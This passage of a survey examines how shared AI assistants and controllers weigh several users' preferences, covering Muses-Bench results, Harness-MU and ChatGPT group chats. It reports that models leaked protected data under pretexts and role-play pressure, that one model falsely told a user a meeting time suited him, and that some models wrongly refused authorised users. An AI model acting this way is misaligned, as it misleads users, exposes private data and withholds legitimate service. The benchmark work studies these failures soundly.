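But a rule that aims for the most votes can neglect a minority. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poor players. The rich player then stopped investing, which hurt everyone and made the rule unpopular. The rich player was protected because the others depended on those investments. A minority without such power would need a guaranteed minimum or another explicit safeguard, and Koster and colleagues suggest changing the objective to protect minorities.

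In later work by an overlapping team, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies resources that people can use up. An AI planner repeatedly gives resources from a common pool to several people, who can keep the proceeds or give some back with interest. If they keep too much, the pool runs down. The researchers again trained neural networks to imitate people, but the planner maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. The planner encouraged people to contribute enough to sustain the pool. The total includes returns from later rounds, but it does not depend on how they are divided among the players.

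### Contact between participants, and what the studies measured

None of these four main designs lets participants talk freely to one another. In the Habermas Machine's protocol, they do not see each other's opinions or criticisms, as Jarrett and colleagues also note. This may make people more candid, but it has the drawbacks of isolation described earlier and gives them no chance to build trust.

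| Design | What participants learn about each other | Measure of agreement | View of the process | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 consensus model | The group's statement, and in one test the others' opinions | Ratings of the statement | Not measured | Not measured |
| Habermas Machine | The group's statements | Ratings of statements and changes in position | Free comments | Not measured |
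| Automated pre-mediator | Nothing new, since the roommates are fictional | None | Trust and confidence | Not measured |
| Democratic AI | Everyone's investments and payouts | Votes | Which rule seemed fairer | Four more rounds, left out of the analysis |

An AI may also improve conversations between people who continue to disagree. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had people argue online about a divisive political issue and gave one person in some pairs an assistant that suggested better wording. That person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The partners of people with the assistant reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views. On average, participants' positions on the policy did not change.

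The Habermas Machine had the opposite strength, since it brought positions closer but gave people no contact with each other. That may be enough for strangers who must approve a text. Ana and Ben live together, so they may gain more from being able to disagree politely than from a statement they both rate highly. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of housemates a shared robot for a month and counting how often each pair kept to its agreement, changed it together or ignored it.

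## Tests and deployments of assistants shared by several users

Researchers usually test shared assistants on simulated users because trials with real people can be slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues published one such test, Muses-Bench, in April 2026. Its scenarios take place in offices, where some users have authority over others and some information is confidential.

### What Muses-Bench tests

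In Muses-Bench, an assistant should choose the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to two kinds of rules that no weight can override. It may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. For example, if only the HR director may see salaries, the assistant must not reveal them to an engineer, however useful the engineer would find them.

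Each user has a private session with the assistant. The assistant reads every session and can add information to a shared context, such as a calendar. It therefore has more information than any single user and has to decide what to pass on.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, up to ten users with different levels of authority send instructions. The model lists the ones it accepts, and its selection score (F1) falls if it accepts an invalid instruction or rejects a valid one. For example, if four instructions are valid and the model accepts five, three of them valid, it scores 2 × 3/(5 + 4), or about 67 per cent. Separate scenarios measure how well the model carries out instructions, using requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

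In the second task, the assistant guards a resource, such as a password, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Other users may try to get it by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or role-playing. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who don't get the resource, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who do.

The third task is to schedule a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios, participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is required.

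### Results for 26 models

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models. The table shows seven of them, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
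| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had the highest average and did best at scheduling meetings, although it still failed at one meeting in five.

Models with similar average scores can have opposite faults. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have averages less than half a point apart. But GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed protected information to unauthorised users and failed to serve two in five authorised users, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all authorised users and leaked information to more than one in five unauthorised users. A company would probably accept wrongful refusals to protect passwords, but would rather risk leaks when the information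 is a list of meeting rooms. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, so the privacy score is of little use without the utility score.

Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62. But the scenarios with conflicts also contained different instructions, which may have been harder. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving four models one user's request at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 90.9 without conflicts and 73.6 with them, scored 87.3 and 66.5 on the same two sets. The gap remained without other users, so conflict cannot explain it for this model. Two weaker models did score higher on the conflicting requests once the other users were removed, by 6 and 11 points.

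### Privacy over a long conversation

Models also became less reliable at protecting information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. In one conversation, Haiku refused an unauthorised user, then revealed a secret session ID when the user invented a pretext, while still saying that it couldn't allow direct access to the vault. A test with only one question would miss such failures.

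The presence of other users affected the models differently. GPT-5.2 gave authorised users the information in more than 99 per cent of cases when they were alone and in 60 per cent when others were taking part. It leaked information in 32 per cent of conversations where an attacker was the only user and in none of those with several users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more when other people were present. Testing an assistant with one user at a time therefore doesn't show how it will behave with several.

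### Why meetings are difficult

A model can fail at scheduling because it doesn't ask for missing information, loses track of who said what, or cannot find a time that fits. To separate these causes, Yang and colleagues repeated the task with the same constraints but had a single organiser answer for all the participants. The success rates of the four models rose by 15 to 32 points, so keeping track of several people was a large part of the difficulty.

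In one example, a participant named Rupert said that on Wednesday he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B scheduled the meeting for 10:30 and told him it had found a time that worked for him too. This is worse than failing to agree on a time, because the others would believe that Rupert had accepted.

Success rates fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker language model played the simulated participants, so GLM-5.3's 80.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often it would succeed with real colleagues. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all faced the same simulated participants.

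### Following given weights

Muses-Bench specifies whose wishes count and how much. In the first task, the person with more authority always takes precedence. In the second, a list determines who may see the information. In the third, everyone has equal weight, and the time must suit all required participants. Yang and colleagues test whether models follow explicit policies and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

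A robot with a perfect score could therefore understand Ana and Ben, remember what each had said and keep their secrets, yet have no rule for choosing between dinner at six and dinner at seven when both have equal authority over it. Muses-Bench can be used to rule out assistants that lack these basic abilities, but not to identify a fair rule for settling such disagreements.

Even at work, a junior employee may have more authority than a senior one, as when a junior designer owns a project on which a director is only advising. Yang and colleagues tested such a case by giving the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and telling the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models followed the stated authority as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit policies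 about ownership, delegation and consent, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions.

### Enforcing access rules outside the model

If a company has written down who may see what, ordinary software can enforce the rules. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A program looks up each user's permissions before the language model runs.
2. A second program decides whose goals take precedence and whether to grant or refuse each request.
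3. Separate copies of the model answer the users, so one user's messages can't influence the answer to another.
4. A final check searches each answer for protected text and replaces the answer with a refusal if the user may not see it.

Fan and colleagues tested four models with this system on Muses-Bench scenarios, and all four reached a privacy score of 100 per cent. The models also served more authorised users. DeepSeek's utility score rose from 60 to 99 per cent, and a GPT model's rose from 26 to 59 per cent.

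The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final check searches for the same strings that the benchmark counts as leaks. If the protected text were "£84,000" and the model wrote "a little over eighty thousand pounds", neither the check nor the benchmark would detect the leak. Before the final check, about 7 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to unauthorised users contained protected text, so the copies writing those answers must have had access to it. Withholding the information from those copies would be safer than removing it afterwards.

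The rise in utility is more useful evidence because the final check only blocks answers. The rise suggests that models refuse fewer legitimate requests when they deal with each user separately. However, separate answers can't settle a conflict over a shared action, such as when to cook dinner.

Many private matters also have no list of people authorised to know about them. *MuPPET* (2026) tests how assistants handle such matters in 562 simulated conversations among coworkers. An assistant speaks for one employee and remembers that employee's earlier private conversations with colleagues. It has to judge which facts from those conversations to share with the group. For example, if a colleague mentioned an illness in confidence, the assistant might avoid scheduling a meeting during a hospital visit but shouldn't announce the reason.

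### ChatGPT group chats

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a public pilot of a shared assistant that began on November 13, 2025, in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would extend group chats worldwide to logged-in users of its free and personal paid plans. A user could invite up to 20 people, and ChatGPT replied or stayed quiet depending on the conversation.

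OpenAI suggested using group chats to find a restaurant that suited everyone or to settle a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". It didn't say in its announcement how ChatGPT should weigh one friend's tastes against another's. Users could write instructions for each chat, so a group could have asked for a rule such as taking turns or avoiding anyone's least favourite option.

ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat or create new memories from it. This prevented it from revealing something a user had told it privately, but it also meant that users had to state their preferences in front of everyone. Suppose one of five friends can't afford an expensive restaurant and doesn't want to say so. That person could tell the assistant in a private session in Muses-Bench, but in a ChatGPT group chat they had to tell the group or hope that someone else suggested a cheaper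 place. Taking turns choosing would also require a record of who chose last time, which ChatGPT couldn't carry into a new chat.

Members of a chat had unequal status. Any member could leave or remove another member, but nobody could remove the chat's creator. The model used for each reply depended partly on the subscription of the person ChatGPT was answering, so a member with a paid plan might get a better answer to the same question. If anyone in the chat was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone, regardless of the adults' preferences.

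The feature lasted less than eight months in its original form. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that users have been unable to create or join group chats since July 9, 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, while users elsewhere can keep sending messages for now. OpenAI says it wants to simplify the product and still believes ChatGPT should become more collaborative.

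This reason doesn't show whether ChatGPT found good compromises. A company can remove a feature that satisfies its users because few people use it, it costs too much or it complicates the product. While the pilot was running, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* reported that most people preferred to use AI one-on-one and that many found talking to a bot in a group awkward. That might have limited demand, but OpenAI's notice gives no usage figures. It also doesn't report whether groups accepted ChatGPT's suggestions or whether some members had more influence than others.

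OpenAI has since added other ways to work with people, though it does not present them as replacements for group chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describes a change of August 25, 2026 that lets a user share a scheduled task. The recipient makes an independent copy with their own settings, which avoids conflict between users. Some subscribers can also have a task respond to messages in a Slack channel, where several colleagues may be writing. The task still follows the instructions of the person who set it up, so the colleagues provide information but the task does not have to serve their preferences.

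Axios describes another shared assistant, from Continua, a company founded by former Google employee David Petrou. Users add it to an existing group chat by phone number or to a Discord chat by username. Petrou says this saves friends from comparing the different answers they have each received from ChatGPT. This benefit is plausible but depends on the friends trusting one answer more than several, and Axios reports no evidence on whether they do.

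### Robots shared by patients and caregivers

A patient and a caregiver differ from colleagues or friends because the caregiver may know more about the task, but the robot acts on the patient's body. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a robot that assesses how frail an older person is and must decide what to do when the patient and caregiver disagree. The paper treats the users' reasons and the robot's own observations as arguments that support or attack one another.

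Each argument starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1. To find its final strength, the program adds up the strengths of the arguments that support it and subtracts the strengths of those that attack it. If the result is E, the final strength is:

τ + (1 − τ) × E²/(1 + E²) when E is positive

τ − τ × E²/(1 + E²) when E is zero or negative

Suppose the robot can repeat a walking test or let the patient rest, and both options have a base score of 0.5. The caregiver argues for repeating the test because the first result was unclear, with a strength of 0.8. The patient's tiredness counts against it, with a strength of 0.6. E is then 0.2, and the test's final strength is about 0.52. Nobody has given an argument about resting, so its strength remains 0.5 and the robot repeats the test. If the robot then sees that the patient is unsteady, it can add another objection with a strength of 0.7. E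 becomes −0.5, the test's strength falls to 0.4, and the robot lets the patient rest.

The method makes it easy to see which reasons led to a decision, and the robot can take new reasons into account without retraining. But the result still depends on the weight, or base score, given to each argument, such as 0.8 for the caregiver's and 0.6 for the patient's. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) proposes calculating these scores from each user's own ranking of the arguments. A ranking can show which of the patient's reasons matters most to the patient, but not how much that reason should count relative to the caregiver's.

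The method could also give users more influence for repeating themselves. If the caregiver stated the same reason in different words and the program counted it as two arguments, E would rise from −0.5 to 0.3. The test's strength would be about 0.54, and the robot would repeat the test even though the patient was unsteady. A designer would need to detect duplicate arguments or limit the total strength of each user's arguments.

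Civit and colleagues have analysed the framework mathematically and applied it to a case study of the frailty assessment. Civit plans to let users challenge a decision in ordinary language by adding an argument or correcting the importance given to one. The robot would explain its choice and could warn users about future decisions before acting on them. He also plans user studies with healthcare partners in Barcelona. Until these take place, it is unknown whether patients would understand the explanations or feel able to contradict a caregiver in front of the robot.

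### Appliances shared by a household

In *Adaptive Multi-User Preference Aggregation Using MORL and Neural User Models*, Kalyanaraman, Khan and colleagues propose a controller for appliances such as air conditioners and washing machines. One neural network per person predicts that person's preferred settings. Another network gives each person a weight, and the controller uses the weighted average of the predicted settings. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights based on the users' average satisfaction and how equally satisfied they are.

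The researchers tested this with five artificial users. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the chosen settings matched each user's preferences. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After 2,000 rounds of training, the average similarity settled between 0.23 and 0.33, which the researchers describe as a stable compromise.

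A compromise can be stable without being good. If the five users' preferences had been equally strong and unrelated, a plain average would have had a similarity of about 0.45 with each of them. So either these users wanted partly opposite things or the learned weights were worse than equal ones. Kalyanaraman and colleagues don't compare their method with a plain average, so their results can't show whether learning the weights helped.

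When users complain, the system retrains the network of whichever person contributed most to the rejected settings. This makes sense if the network had misjudged what that person wanted. But suppose Ben really likes the room at 18 degrees and Ana complains that it is too cold. The system might then change its accurate record of Ben's preference, when it needed to change how it balanced his preference with Ana's.

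Averaging users' preferences also doesn't work for every appliance. If Ana wants the thermostat at 24 degrees and Ben wants it at 18, both may accept 21. But if Ana wants to run the washing machine at seven in the morning and Ben at eleven at night, the average is three in the afternoon, which may suit neither.

### Traffic lights that count votes

In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated a traffic light controller that lets approaching drivers vote every five seconds. Each driver votes for all drivers to have either fewer stops, which reduces emissions, or shorter waits.

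The researchers first trained one neural network to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting. Each network scores two actions, keeping the light as it is and switching it, and drivers' votes determine how much each network's scores count. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers vote for fewer stops and 40 per cent for less waiting. The first network scores keeping the light at 0.55 and switching it at 0.45, while the second scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. Majority voting uses only the first network's scores, so the light stays as it is. Proportional voting weights each network's scores by its share of the vote, so keeping the light scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, switching it scores 0.63, and the light changes.

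Korecki and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times at each of six traffic levels, with half of the drivers preferring fewer stops and half preferring shorter waits. The network that minimised stops never switched the light, which left one road waiting forever, while the network that minimised waiting switched constantly and made many cars stop. Both voting methods avoided these extremes, and proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels. But in light traffic, a controller trained on a fixed combination of the two aims caused fewer stops and shorter waits than proportional voting. Voting was most useful in heavy traffic, where each fixed combination did poorly on one of the aims.

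Korecki and colleagues assume that drivers vote truthfully for the aim they prefer, without knowing exactly how the result will affect them. A real driver at a red light would know that voting for shorter waits might turn it green, and a driver with a green light would have a reason to vote for fewer stops. Drivers who wait longer also vote more often, since a minute's wait allows 12 votes. This could help a neglected road, but only if its drivers vote for shorter waits. In the simulation, drivers' preferences never changed, however long they waited.

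### How the setting changes the design

The table compares the five settings. The entries for work are based on Muses-Bench, and those for friends on ChatGPT's group chats. Where a source doesn't specify whether people can leave or contest a decision, the entry gives the usual situation in that setting.

| Setting | Who sets the weights | What users may see | Can they leave? | How often decisions recur | How they can contest a decision | Evidence |
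|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | The employer, through ranks and access lists | What their role allows | Seldom without changing jobs | Many times a day | Appeal to whoever owns the task or the data | Tests with simulated users |
| Friends | Nobody, unless the group writes instructions | The whole chat | At any time | Now and then | Reply, or ignore the suggestion | Public use, but no published results on fairness |
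| Patient and caregiver | The designer or users, through base scores | The arguments and their strengths | The patient often can't | Several times in a session | Add or correct an argument (planned) | Mathematical analysis and a case study |
| Occupants of a home | A program that learns from satisfaction | The resulting settings | Only by moving out | Every day | Report dissatisfaction | Simulation with five artificial users |
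| Drivers | Other drivers, through votes | The traffic light | Only by taking another road | Every five seconds | Complain to the road authority later | Simulation of one crossroads |

People who can't leave need more protection from a bad rule. If a group chat recommends a restaurant that one friend dislikes, the friend can object or stay at home. A patient who depends on a robot for meals or exercise may be unable to do either. The robot should therefore let the patient refuse any physical action, without weighing the refusal against the caregiver's arguments. A caregiver could still explain the risks of refusing or call a doctor.

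The more often a system makes decisions, the less people can take part in each one. Friends can discuss a holiday for a week, but road users can't negotiate over a traffic light every five seconds. For fast decisions, people can only choose the rule in advance and review its results later. At a crossroads, the road authority could publish the longest waits on each road. It could also set a maximum wait, so that the controller can't leave one road at red forever.

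A record of past benefits is most useful when the same people keep returning. If Ben had chosen the temperature at home on most evenings, the controller could give Ana more weight. Most drivers pass through a crossroads too briefly for such a record, and identifying each car would reveal where people travel. A traffic-light controller could instead keep a total for each road, although this wouldn't help a driver who met red lights all over town.

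Letting users contest an assistant's decisions helps only if doing so can change what caused the problem. At work, an employee may need to have an outdated access list corrected, but the assistant shouldn't be able to change the list just because someone asks. At home, a user should be able to say whether the system misunderstood her preferences or understood them but gave them too little weight. These complaints require different corrections, but a "dissatisfied" button records both in the same way.
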